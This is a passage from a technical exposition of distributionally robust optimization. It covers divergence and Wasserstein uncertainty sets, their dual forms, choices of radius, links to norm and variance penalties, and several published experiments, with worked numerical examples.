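Ben-Tal and colleagues' theorem partly remedies this, because it allows extra linear constraints on the probabilities, each with its own multiplier in the dual. If the first three of the five examples come from one group and the last two from another, the modeller can fix the groups' shares at 60% and 40%. At temperature 0.5, the last example then gets a weight of 0.34 instead of 0.65. The modeller must know the groups to write such a constraint, and a mislabelled example can still gain weight while others in its group lose it.

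### A radius from the sample size

For Ben-Tal and colleagues the main purpose of these sets was to cover sampling error. Suppose an uncertain quantity has m possible outcomes and the modeller has N observations. They use the radius

ρ = f″(1) · c / (2N)

where c is the 95th percentile of the chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For large N, the set then contains the true distribution with a probability of about 95%. Every member of the Cressie–Read family has f″(1) = 1, so they all share the same radius. With three outcomes, c is 5.99, which gives a radius of 0.030 for 100 observations and 0.003 for 1,000.

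They tested the approach on a seller with 12 products, each with a demand of 4, 8 or 10 units. They computed orders from estimated probabilities, then evaluated them on 10,000 sampled versions of the true probabilities. When the aim was to maximize total profit, the robust orders earned less on average for small samples and about the same for large ones. When the aim was to maximize the profit of the least profitable product, the robust orders did better on average and avoided large losses.

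These results support the method as protection against estimation error. They provide little evidence of how it handles changes in demand, because the sampled probabilities were spread around the estimates so that about 95% fell within a chi-square set of the size given by the theory.

The radius formula also requires a fixed list of outcomes, each observed many times. Photographs don't meet this requirement, because almost every new photograph is an outcome absent from the data. If the true distribution is continuous, it gives the training examples zero probability, so no reweighting of them can reproduce it.

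### Smoothed divergence sets

In *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) studied how this gap affects guarantees. They wanted the worst-case loss to be an upper bound on the true expected loss for all decisions at once, with a failure probability that shrinks exponentially as data accumulate.

Sets limited to the observed examples cannot provide this guarantee for all distributions. Their worst-case loss never exceeds the largest observed loss, and a rare, high-loss outcome may be missing from the data. An outcome with probability 0.001 is absent from a sample of 1,000 about 37% of the time. For any exponential rate, some outcome is rare enough that the chance of missing it falls more slowly than that rate as the sample grows.

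Liu, Van Parys and Lam therefore start from the KL divergence with its arguments exchanged, which gives an uncertainty set whose distributions can put some probability on unobserved points. With finitely many outcomes, this set gives the guarantee they want, and no smaller closed, convex set does. With continuous data, the guarantee can fail. They construct a family of continuous loss functions for which, at any radius below log 2, the best decision under the robust objective has a true expected loss above its worst-case estimate with probability one. The family is flexible enough that, for any sample, some decision does much better on the observed points than on the whole distribution, as when a model memorizes its training data.

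Their repair lets the adversary first move the data slightly, up to a Wasserstein distance of ε, and then choose any distribution in the divergence set around the result. If the data space is bounded, any positive ε restores the guarantee, however complex the family of models is. The dual replaces the original loss with an inflated one that accounts for the movement, and it remains tractable if the inflated loss is easy to compute.

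The guarantee can require a great deal of data. For a version that measures movement by the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, a relative of the Wasserstein distance, the bound on the failure probability is

(8/ε)^C · e^(−ρN)

where C is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the data space. For numbers between −1 and 1, with ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, C is 20 and the bound falls below 1 only after about 880 observations. For points in a three-dimensional cube with sides of the same length, C is at least 8,000 and the bound needs more than 350,000 observations. For images it has no practical value, although the smoothed set may still be useful there.

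The candidate distributions can also be smoothed. *Distributionally Robust Optimization Based on Kernel Density Estimation and Mean-Entropic Value-at-Risk* spreads each observed loss into a smooth bump and lets the adversary reweight the bumps. Working with one-dimensional losses avoids estimating a density over high-dimensional data.

### Primal methods for sets with a difficult dual

The derivation above is short because an f-divergence set has only two constraints and the adversary can treat each example separately. Sets that combine covariances, distances and local information about parts of the data space may have no compact dual, or their dual may be hard for solvers to handle. Tian and Zeng (2026), in *A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization*, avoid the dual of the full problem and search directly for distributions with high expected loss.

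Their algorithm, BiCS (bilevel cutting set), keeps a finite list of data points and alternates between two steps:

- Find the best decision against every distribution in the uncertainty set that uses only points on the list.
- Find the worst distribution in the full set for that decision. If it violates a limit on expected loss, add all of its points to the list and repeat.

The second step is feasible because, under suitable conditions on the tails, a set defined by T moment constraints has a worst distribution that places all its probability on at most T + 1 points.

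Earlier methods often stored each bad distribution with fixed weights. Tian and Zeng let the adversary combine points from different rounds and assign them new weights. For example, suppose an uncertain quantity a takes the values 0, 1 or 2 and has a mean of at most 1.5. A decision x ≥ 0 has loss a²x, and its expected loss must not exceed 1. The search has found two distributions, one with equal weights on 0 and 1, the other with weights of 2/3 on 1 and 1/3 on 2. With fixed weights, the larger expected loss is 2x, so x = 0.5 appears safe. After pooling the points, the adversary can put 1/4 on 0 and 3/4 on 2, so the expected loss is 3x and x can be at most 1/3.

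In experiments with moment and Wasserstein sets, the algorithm substantially outperformed the dual formulations Tian and Zeng compared it with, and it solved some cases for which those formulations were unavailable. It also produces the worst distribution explicitly, so a modeller can check whether it is plausible. The convergence proof assumes that every round finds an optimal decision, which is realistic for many planning problems but not for training a neural network.

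## 2015 onward: Wasserstein sets, which admit data never observed

A KL or chi-square set contains only reweightings of the sample, so it never contains a continuous true distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, gave this as a reason to use Wasserstein sets, which include distributions with unobserved points. Pflug and Wozabal had used such sets for portfolio selection in 2007, but only with a finite list of possible outcomes. For continuous data, the best available methods relied on global optimization, which was slow and could miss the worst distribution.

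### Which sets reach unobserved points

Some f-divergence sets also admit points outside the sample. Suppose the adversary puts probability m on a point to which P gives a tiny probability ε. The point adds ε · f(r) = m · f(r)/r to the divergence, where r = m/ε is the density ratio. As ε goes to zero, r goes to infinity, so the amount an unobserved point adds depends on the limit of f(r)/r. Kuhn and colleagues use this limit to classify the common divergences. If f grows faster than linearly, the limit is infinite, and the set excludes every distribution that puts probability outside the support of P. If f grows only linearly, the limit is finite, and the set can include such distributions. Total variation, with f(r) = |r − 1|/2, is the best-known example of linear growth.

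The table shows the cost of taking 10% of the weight evenly from all training examples and putting it on one unobserved point.

| Measure | Limit of f(r)/r | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| KL | infinite | infinite |
| Chi-square | infinite | infinite |
| Total variation | 1/2 | 0.100 |
| KL with arguments exchanged | 1 | 0.105 |
| Chi-square with arguments exchanged | 1/2 | 0.056 |
| Wasserstein | does not apply | 0.1 × average distance to the new point |

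Total variation treats moving probability to a near-copy of a training photograph the same as moving it to random noise, so the adversary can pick the worst point in the whole data space. In the five-loss example, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary take 0.1 of the probability from the example with the lowest loss. Moving it to the worst observed example raises the expected loss from 0.40 to 0.51. If the model has a loss of 20 somewhere in the data space, moving the probability there raises the expected loss to 2.39, and if the loss is unbounded, so is the worst-case expected loss. Much of the literature therefore uses what Kuhn and colleagues call restricted sets, which require Q to stay on the support of P. The Wasserstein distance needs no such condition because it takes into account how far the probability moves.

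### One perturbation problem per example

A transport plan from the empirical distribution specifies where each example's 1/n probability goes. Let Qᵢ be the distribution of destinations for example zᵢ. The adversary chooses Q₁, …, Qₙ to maximize the average of E_{Qᵢ}[ℓ(z)] while keeping the average of E_{Qᵢ}[c(zᵢ, z)] within the transport budget ρ. Only this shared budget links the adversary's choices for different examples.

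As with divergence sets, replacing the constraint with a price λ ≥ 0 lets the adversary treat each example separately. It does best to send the example's whole share to whichever point offers the largest loss net of transport. This gives the dual form

worst-case loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of λρ + (1/n) · [φ(z₁) + … + φ(zₙ)]

where φ(zᵢ) = max over z of ℓ(z) − λc(zᵢ, z)

(If the transport cost is the p-th power of a distance and ρ bounds the Wasserstein distance rather than its p-th power, ρᵖ replaces ρ.) The search over all distributions on a continuous space is now n separate searches for a damaging perturbation that share one number.

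The right-hand side is an upper bound for every λ. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved equality when the data space is closed and convex and the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. Later papers extended the result to much more general spaces and losses. Under Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's conditions, the whole problem becomes a finite convex program. It is a linear program if the pieces of the loss are linear and the distance is the sum or the maximum of the changes in each coordinate.

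The adversary in a Wasserstein set, unlike the one in an f-divergence set, also uses the loss at points near the observed examples. An example that the model classifies correctly can therefore matter a great deal if a small change to it would make the model wrong.

The worst-case loss is finite only if the transport cost grows at least as fast as the loss. Suppose all the data lie at 0, the loss is z² and the cost is plain distance. Within a radius of ρ, the adversary can move a fraction ρ/t of the probability to the point t, at a total cost of ρ, which gives an expected loss of ρt. Since t can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case loss is infinite at every positive radius. With squared distance as the cost, the worst-case loss is finite.

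### Norm penalties

For logistic regression the perturbation problems have a simple answer. A linear classifier with weights w has margin m = y(w · x) on an example with label y = ±1, and its loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Suppose the adversary may move inputs at a cost equal to the distance but may not change labels. Moving x by one unit can raise the loss by at most the dual norm of the weights,

‖w‖\* = max of w · v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1

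and the increase per unit approaches ‖w‖\* far out on the wrong side of the decision boundary. If λ is below ‖w‖\*, the adversary gains without limit by moving an example ever further. If λ is at least ‖w‖\*, no move pays and φ(zᵢ) is just the loss at zᵢ. The cheapest admissible price is λ = ‖w‖\*, so

worst-case loss = average training loss + ρ‖w‖\*

*Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) proved that an adversary choosing from a Wasserstein set adds the set's radius times the dual norm of the weights to the average loss. With a radius of 0.1 and a dual norm of 3, the adversary adds 0.3. Statisticians had long added such a penalty to combat overfitting, and the theorem identifies its coefficient with the radius.

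How distance between inputs is measured determines which norm appears in the penalty. Under Euclidean distance the dual norm is also Euclidean, so the weights (2, 2, 1) have norm 3. If distance is instead the largest change in any one feature, the adversary can change every feature by that amount without increasing the distance. The dual norm is then the sum of absolute weights, here 5, and this penalty tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

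A similar penalty appears in portfolio selection. Kuhn and colleagues recount a result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal showing that the best portfolio splits the money equally among all assets as the radius goes to infinity.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also let the adversary flip a label, which counts as moving the example a distance κ. Flipping the label of an example with margin m raises its loss by exactly m, since log(1 + eᵐ) − log(1 + e^(−m)) = m. The adversary therefore gains by flipping when m exceeds λκ, which adds the average of max(0, m − λκ) to the worst-case loss. This term penalizes confidence in the training labels and vanishes as κ goes to infinity. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, their solver took 9.2 seconds with flips, 4.2 seconds with the ordinary penalty, and 2.1 seconds with no penalty.

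They caution that an infinite κ assumes that the input determines the label and that the recorded labels contain no errors, which is untenable in most applications. It also fixes the class proportions at their training values. If half the training labels are positive and the true share is 50.3%, no transport plan can turn one distribution into the other without flipping labels, so the true distribution is infinitely far away and no radius can include it.

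### What is left of the robustness claim

Training a logistic regression with a norm penalty solves a Wasserstein DRO problem. The robust formulation produces the same weights, so its model performs no better on a changed population than the penalized model.

If a model's loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, its expected losses under two distributions differ by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between them. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive this bound from a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein. For example, a model with L = 3 and an average training loss of 0.4 has an expected loss of at most 0.7 on any distribution within a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 from the training data. The bound holds however the model was trained, and robust training only finds the model for which it is lowest.

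The distributions that come close to the bound are also implausible. In the logistic example, the adversary can nearly reach the full increase of 0.3 by moving 0.1% of the probability a distance of 100. If those examples start with a margin of 2, they end with a margin of −298, and the average loss rises by 0.298. Moving a smaller share farther brings the increase closer to 0.3, but no distribution reaches it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a similar example in which no worst distribution exists. A slight change to every example would usually raise the loss much less for the same transport cost.

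A norm penalty also doesn't account for which features are likely to change. The weights (2, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 2) have the same Euclidean norm and so receive the same penalty, but the second model is safer if only the first feature will shift in deployment. A modeller who knows this can let the uncertainty set include larger shifts in the first feature, which penalizes its weight more heavily. The robust view is useful here because the modeller can choose the norm based on which inputs are likely to change in deployment and by how much.

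The equivalence also does not always hold. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) shows that ρ times the steepest slope of the loss is always an upper bound on the increase, and that it is exact if the data space is unbounded and the loss attains this slope far from the data. The bound can be loose when the data are bounded, as pixel intensities are. Suppose a single feature lies between 0 and 1, its weight is 3, and every training example has x = 1 and a positive label. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary's best move is to shift a tenth of the probability to x = 0, which raises the average loss by 0.064, while the penalty is 0.3.

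If the cost is squared distance, small moves become cheap relative to large ones. For a loss whose gradient changes smoothly, Gao shows that the increase is then close to

ρ · √(average of ‖∇ℓ(zᵢ)‖²)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the data, and the error is at most proportional to ρ². This penalty depends on where the examples lie. For a logistic model with weight norm 3, an example on the decision boundary has a gradient norm of 1.5, and one with margin 3 has a gradient norm of only 0.14. Penalties of this kind are also common in deep learning, where the choice of transport cost became a subject of its own from 2017.

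### A radius that hardly shrinks

If the uncertainty set contains P, a model's worst-case loss is at least its expected loss under P. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn turned this into a guarantee for finite samples. For data in d dimensions whose tails decay fast enough, and for n large enough, they set

ρ = (log(c₁/β) / (c₂n))^(1/max(d, 2))

where β is the permitted probability of failure and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the dimension and the tails. With probability at least 1 − β, the set contains P, and the expected loss of the robust decision is no higher than the worst-case loss the optimizer reports. As n grows, the radius goes to zero, and if the loss is well behaved, the robust decision approaches the best one for P.

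The radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), which is slow when the dimension d is large. In 10 dimensions, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. In 100 dimensions, ten times as much data reduces it by 2.3%. A better estimate of P from the same sample doesn't avoid this problem if it also consists of n points. The 2019 tutorial notes that even the best n-point approximation of a continuous distribution approaches it no faster than n^(−1/d), because n points leave large gaps in a high-dimensional space.

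Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn considered the formula too conservative for practical use, because its constants are loose and the worst-case loss can be a valid bound even when the set does not contain P. They recommended choosing the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping, which usually gives a much smaller set. Both methods test the model on data from the same source as the training set, so the radius they select accounts for sampling error but not for how far the deployment distribution will move.

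### Guarantees without containing P

One reply is that the set need not contain P. Blanchet and co-authors, whose work Gao summarizes, required only that the set contain at least one distribution whose best model is also the best model for P.

Estimating a mean shows how much smaller this lets the radius be. The mean minimizes expected squared error, so the set only has to include some distribution with the same mean as P. Shifting every training example by the difference between the true mean and the sample mean produces one, and its Wasserstein distance from the training data is the length of that shift. For 10,000 examples with 100 independent standard normal features, that length is about 0.1. To contain P itself, the set would need a radius at least as large as the average distance from a new data point to the nearest training example, which is about 11.

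Blanchet and co-authors found that a radius proportional to 1/√n is enough for a broad range of problems. However, their result is asymptotic in n and assumes a fixed dimension, whereas robust methods are most attractive when data are scarce and the dimension is high.

Gao closed much of this gap with a guarantee for finite samples. With a radius of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, the following holds with high probability for every model in the class at once:

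expected loss under P ≤ worst-case loss + a remainder of order 1/n

The proof considers only the gap between a model's average loss on the sample and its expected loss under P, instead of the distance between distributions. This gap is small when the model's loss varies little across the data space, and the worst-case loss already includes a penalty for that variation. Guarantees for divergence sets are similar but use the variance of the loss instead of its slope. The dimension still has an effect through the constants and the complexity of the model class, but Gao finds this effect mild in examples such as linear prediction and portfolio choice.

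The drawback of the smaller radius is that the guarantee becomes a bound on overfitting for a particular class of models, and no longer comes from a set of plausible distributions that includes the true one.

### Using independence

An uncertainty set that contains P is still useful when many decision problems share the same uncertainty, as in control, where a system replans at every step. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023, *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*) shrink the set while still aiming to contain P, by assuming that the data consist of independent components. They build a Wasserstein ball for each component and include only joint distributions in which the components are independent and each component's distribution lies in its ball.

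For ten robots, each subject to its own three-dimensional disturbance, an ordinary ball in 30 dimensions needs about a billion times as much data to halve its radius, while a separate three-dimensional ball for each robot needs eight times as much. If each ball contains its component's distribution with probability 99.5%, the combined set contains P with probability 95%. Assuming independence is reasonable for robots that do not affect one another, but it would be badly wrong for the pixels of a photograph, since neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

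Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with I.I.D. Structure*, study losses that depend on several independent draws from the same unknown distribution, such as the disturbances to a system at successive moments. An ordinary ball around the joint distribution lets the adversary correlate the draws. Suppose the estimated distribution puts all its probability at 0, the transport cost is squared distance and the loss is (x₁ − x₂)²/2. If the draws are independent, the expected loss equals the distribution's variance, which is at most ρ under a transport budget of ρ per draw. An adversary who can correlate the draws can set x₁ = √ρ and x₂ = −√ρ, which stays within the same budget and gives a loss of 2ρ. In another of their examples, the worst case with independent draws is 0 at every radius, while the ordinary ball gives at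 least ρ.

Requiring independence makes the set non-convex, because a mixture of two distributions with independent draws generally has dependent draws, so the usual duality theorem no longer applies. Kharitenko and colleagues approximate the set with a sequence of larger sets that do admit a dual. They use M draws instead of two, require the joint distribution to stay the same when the draws are reordered, and let M grow. In the example whose true worst case is 0, the bound at ρ = 1 is at most 4/(M − 1), so 41 draws bring it to at most 0.1. The bounds converge to the exact value whenever the loss is concave. The method does not help ordinary supervised learning, where the loss depends on one example at a time.

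### Moving and reweighting together

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, analyse sets that let the adversary both reweight the examples and move them (OT stands for optimal transport). The distance from P to Q is the cheapest way to reweight P into some intermediate distribution and then move that distribution's probability to Q:

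D(Q, P) = min over R of [f-divergence of R from P + transport cost from R to Q]

The dual form is the one for the f-divergence, with the perturbed loss φ(z) in place of ℓ(z). For KL it is

min over λ > 0 of λρ + λ log E_P[e^(φ(z)/λ)]

The adversary first looks for the most damaging perturbation of each example, then gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses after perturbation. Suppose small perturbations that carry no penalty raise the five losses from 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.2 to 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.3. At λ = 0.5, the second example's weight rises from 0.09 to 0.24 because it lies close to a point where the model fails. Earlier experiments had found that this reweighting improves adversarial training, which trains neural networks on deliberately perturbed inputs.

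The smoothed divergence sets of Liu, Van Parys and Lam also combine movement and reweighting, but their guarantee is only an upper bound on the loss. Birrell and Shen prove that, at a fixed radius, the lowest worst-case loss computed from a sample converges to the value computed from P itself. Protection against real change requires this kind of guarantee. For pure transport sets with losses between 0 and 1 and 1,000 examples, the probability is below 1% that the sample value exceeds the value under P by more than 0.05 plus a term for the complexity of the model class. The bound for the combined sets has additional terms and covers only classification.

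The transport costs in this analysis do not allow labels to change, but the reweighting step can still shift class proportions. Raising the share of positive labels from 50% to 50.3% puts a distribution infinitely far away under transport alone, but adds only about 0.00002 of KL divergence.

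## 2016 onward: protection against sampling error as a penalty on variance

An adversary with a small Wasserstein budget in effect penalizes the slope of the loss. An adversary who reweights the data within a small divergence set penalizes how much the loss varies from one training example to the next. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, worked this out for a chi-square set of radius ρ/n. Here ρ is a constant, so the set shrinks as the number of examples n grows. If a model's training losses have average ℓ̄ and variance s², then

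worst-case loss = ℓ̄ + √(2ρs²/n)

provided that none of the weights this formula requires is negative.

### From weights to variance

Write the adversary's weight on example i as 1/n + uᵢ. The weights must add up to 1, so the changes uᵢ add up to zero. The chi-square divergence of these weights from equal weights is (n/2)(u₁² + … + uₙ²), so a radius of ρ/n means

u₁² + … + uₙ² ≤ 2ρ/n²

The expected loss under the new weights is ℓ̄ plus the sum of uᵢ(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄). Subtracting ℓ̄ inside the sum is harmless because the uᵢ add up to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. The length of u is at most √(2ρ)/n and the length of the vector of deviations ℓᵢ − ℓ̄ is √(ns²), so the increase is at most √(2ρs²/n). The adversary reaches this bound by making uᵢ proportional to ℓᵢ − ℓ̄, which gives the weights

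(1/n) · [1 + √(2ρ/n) · (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)/s]

For the losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.2, the average is 0.4 and the variance is 0.164. With ρ = 0.5, the radius is 0.1 and the penalty is √(0.164/5) = 0.181, so the worst-case loss is 0.4 + 0.181 = 0.581. The worst-case distribution gives these losses weights of 0.134, 0.156, 0.156, 0.178 and 0.377, in the same order.

The formula fails once the radius is so large that an easy example would need a negative weight, which here means above 0.91. At radius 2 it gives 1.210, more than the largest loss. Raising the smallest loss from 0.1 to 0.2 would then lower the formula's value to 1.204, so minimizing the formula would reward doing worse on an easy example. The actual worst-case loss is 1.2 in both cases, because the adversary cannot use negative weights.

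If the losses lie in a range of width M, the formula is exact when n is at least 2ρM²/s². For smaller n, it overstates the worst-case loss by at most 2Mρ/n. For example, with losses between 0 and 1, a variance of 0.05 and ρ = 1.35, the formula is exact for 54 or more examples.

### A convex substitute

When a model's losses vary widely, their average is an unreliable estimate of its expected loss. Suppose that on 1,000 examples one model has an average loss of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has an average of 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.1. ERM selects the first model, although the standard error of that model's average is 0.016, larger than the 0.01 gap between the two averages. With ρ = 1.35, the penalized losses are 0.326 and 0.315, so minimizing the penalized loss selects the second model.

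Maurer and Pontil had already proposed adding such a penalty to the average loss and proved guarantees for it, but the resulting problem is generally not convex, even when the loss is convex. Suppose the loss is |θ − x|, with x equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Its standard deviation is 0.75 at θ = 0 but 0.71 at θ = ±0.25, and a convex function cannot be lower on both sides of a point than at the point itself. Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof that even simple problems of this kind are NP-hard. One exception is portfolio selection, where the loss is linear in the amounts invested, so its standard deviation is convex.

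The worst-case loss, by contrast, is convex whenever the loss is, because it is a maximum of convex functions. The two objectives can still agree over much of the parameter space, because the variance penalty breaks convexity only where it would require negative weights, and the robust objective differs from it there.

Instead of fixing a radius, a modeller can subtract λ times the chi-square divergence from the expected loss when searching for the worst distribution. The resulting penalty is s²/(2λ), proportional to the variance rather than its square root, again if no weight turns negative. For the five losses and λ = 1, the objective is 0.4 + 0.082 = 0.482. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) notes that this version is easy to estimate without bias from small batches of data.

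### What the guarantees promise

With high probability, every model in the class satisfies

expected loss under P ≤ worst-case loss + a remainder of order Mρ/n

The learner can compute the worst-case loss, so it serves as a certificate for the trained model. For example, if the losses lie between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and ρ = 50, then at 10,000 examples the variance penalty is 0.02 and the remainder is about 0.018. At a million examples the penalty is 0.002 and the remainder about 0.0002, so with large samples the penalty makes up nearly all of the allowance for sampling error.

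The theorem's constants are loose, though. Setting ρ = 50 limits the failure probability to about 3% for a single fixed model. Choosing among a million models requires a ρ of about 170, and for a class with d parameters the required ρ grows in proportion to d log n. When d exceeds n, as it does in most neural networks, the certificate is vacuous.

Duchi and Namkoong also bound the expected loss of the model that robust training selects. Up to a remainder of order ρ/n, it is at most the smallest value, over all models, of

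expected loss + 2√(2ρ · variance of the loss / n)

If some model has both a nearly minimal expected loss and a small variance, robust training does almost as well as that model, with an error that shrinks like 1/n. Comparable bounds for ERM usually contain a term of order 1/√n. The weaker bound alone doesn't prove that ERM performs worse, but ERM does fall behind in at least one constructed example.

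An observation x is 0 with probability δ and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the loss is |θ − x| − |x| with θ between −1 and 1. The expected loss is δ|θ|, so θ = 0 is best. Let δ be 0.1, and suppose a sample of 100 contains 51 ones, 39 minus ones and 10 zeros. For positive θ the average loss is −0.02θ, so ERM chooses θ = 1 and incurs an expected loss of 0.1. The standard deviation of the loss in the sample is almost exactly θ. With ρ = 1.35 the penalty is about 0.16θ, which outweighs the 0.02θ reduction in average loss, so robust training chooses θ = 0.

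If δ = 1/√n, ERM's excess loss is at least 1/√n with a probability that does not vanish as n grows. With ρ = 3 log n, the robust excess loss is at most 45 log n / n with probability at least 1 − 4/n. This bound shrinks faster than 1/√n, but drops below it only at about 330,000 observations. Duchi and Namkoong admit that the example is contrived. Its best model has the same loss on every observation, so a variance penalty favours it.

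The same preference for low variance can do harm. Let x be 1 with probability 0.55 and −1 otherwise, with loss |θ − x|. The best choice is θ = 1, with an expected loss of 0.9, while θ = 0 has a loss of 1 on every observation. In a sample of 100 with 55 ones, ERM correctly picks θ = 1. Robust training with ρ = 1.35 picks θ = 0, because at this sample size the penalty on variance outweighs the lower average loss of θ = 1.

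In classical estimation problems, where ERM is close to optimal, the drawback of the robust estimate is bias. It has the same asymptotic variance as the ERM estimate, but its centre shifts by an amount of order √(ρ/n) in the direction that reduces the standard deviation of the loss. For example, with squared error, 1,000 observations from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and ρ = 1.35, the estimate of the mean is about 0.037 too high, compared with an ordinary standard error of 0.032. In linear regression with a correct model and normal noise, the shift is zero because the noise is symmetric, which makes the standard deviation of the loss flat at the true parameters.

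### A calibrated radius

A ρ of 50 or 170 is far more than large samples require. In *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016), Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong derived a much smaller value from empirical likelihood, a method that the statistician Art Owen developed to build confidence intervals by reweighting data.

For a single fixed model, the expected losses under the distributions in the set range from ℓ̄ − √(2ρs²/n) to ℓ̄ + √(2ρs²/n), by the variance formula and its counterpart for the best case. Setting 2ρ to 3.84, the square of 1.96, makes this range the usual 95% confidence interval for a mean. If only the upper limit matters, 2ρ = 2.71 is enough for 95% confidence, so ρ is about 1.35.

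Duchi and colleagues proved that the same values of ρ work when the model is chosen by minimizing the worst-case loss. If the best model is unique and the loss meets conditions on its smoothness and tails, the probability that the smallest worst-case loss exceeds the lowest expected loss of any model tends to exactly 95% as the sample grows. Every smooth f-divergence with f″(1) = 1 needs the same ρ, because the divergences differ only near the edges of large sets. On the five losses, the worst-case loss is 0.597 for a KL set of radius 0.1 and 0.581 for a chi-square set of the same radius.

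For 100 possible outcomes, Ben-Tal and colleagues use a radius of about 62/n, because their set has to contain the true distribution. The calibrated radius is 1.35/n, because its set has to cover only a single number, the lowest achievable expected loss.

The result is asymptotic, and simulations show how long the limit can take to arrive. Duchi and colleagues built two-sided intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% and counted how often they contained the true optimum:

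| Sample size | Portfolio of 20 assets | Newsvendor with 20 items | CVaR of heavy-tailed losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 30% | 29% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 93% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 95% | 67% |
| 100,000 | – | – | 94% |

In the last column, the probability of a deviation larger than t falls only as 1/t³. Ordinary intervals based on the normal distribution did better in small samples, covering the newsvendor optimum 91% of the time with 20 observations. Optimizing over a small sample fits the decision to chance patterns in the data, and an adversary who can only reweight that sample does not fully correct for this. The shortfall is worst when the average depends on rare, large losses that the sample may not contain.

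### Three experiments

Duchi and Namkoong began with a simulation designed to suit their method. The task was to find a point v in 50 dimensions from losses that contain a noise term. The noise disappears at v, so the best model's loss again has no variance. They ran 1,200 trials for each setting. With a medium noise level and 100 observations, the average excess loss was 0.042 for ERM and 0.0076 for robust training. With 500 observations, it was 0.0084 for ERM and nearly zero for robust training.

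The other two experiments used real data and logistic regression. One task was to predict whether an enzyme of the HIV-1 virus cuts a given protein fragment. Of the 6,590 examples, 1,360 were positive, and each had 50,960 features. The results are averages over 50 random splits, with nine tenths of the data for training:

| ρ | Test error | Error on positives | Error on negatives | Logistic loss |
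|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% | 0.171 |
| 100 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% | 0.176 |
| 1,000 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% | 0.194 |
| 10,000 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% | 0.303 |

The error on the rare class fell by about four percentage points, with almost no increase in error on the common class. But the average logistic loss, which both methods are meant to keep low, rose by more than 75%. Duchi and Namkoong could not explain why classification improved while the loss got worse.

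The third experiment trained classifiers to assign Reuters news articles to four overlapping categories, using a tenth of the 804,414 articles for training and the rest for testing. Economics was the rarest category, with about 15% of the articles. The ERM classifier found 67.6% of the economics articles. With ρ = 100,000 this share rose to 76.8%, while the share of economics labels that were correct fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. With ρ = 1,000,000 the classifier found 79.7% of the economics articles, but only 74.8% of its economics labels were correct.

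These gains are useful, but they provide little evidence about sampling error, which the theory addresses with shrinking sets. They are better evidence about large changes in the data. In the HIV experiment, ρ = 10,000 means a radius of 1.69, thousands of times the calibrated one. A radius of 1.92 is enough to move all the weight to the positive examples, so the adversary could come close to training on this rare class alone. The experiments also do not compare the method with simply giving the rare class more weight, which requires only the labels.

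### A radius that stays fixed

In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) developed the theory for large changes. They keep the radius fixed at ρ as the amount of data grows, so the quantity to estimate is the worst-case loss over the set around P itself rather than the expected loss under P.

They measure how far the trained model's worst-case loss exceeds the lowest possible one. For bounded losses and a Cressie–Read divergence with k > 1, the excess is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

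n^(−1/max(q, 2)), where q = k/(k − 1)

For chi-square and every larger k, the error shrinks at the rate 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. For k = 1.5 the exponent is −1/3 and halving the error takes eight times as much data, and for k = 1.25 it takes 32 times as much. Sets with smaller k contain more extreme reweightings. Matching lower bounds show that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can improve on these rates for all distributions.

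The reason is that rare events affect the worst-case loss more when the adversary is stronger. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, so its expected loss is 0.001. With the calibrated set for 1,000 examples, the worst-case loss is about 0.003. At a fixed radius of 0.5, it is 0.033 for chi-square and 0.060 for k = 1.5. If a sample misses the event, the estimated worst-case loss is zero for all of these sets, so the error is negligible for the calibrated set and large for the fixed ones. In general, an event with probability 1/n can change the worst-case loss by an amount of order n^(−1/q), and n observations often miss it.

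Training against a fixed chi-square set keeps the 1/√n rate but still needs more data, because the adversary concentrates weight on fewer examples. When the weights are at a divergence of ρ from equal weights, n examples carry about as much information as n/(1 + 2ρ) equally weighted ones. For the change in the age mix of the Californian income data, where ρ is 1.125, 10,000 examples count as roughly 3,100.

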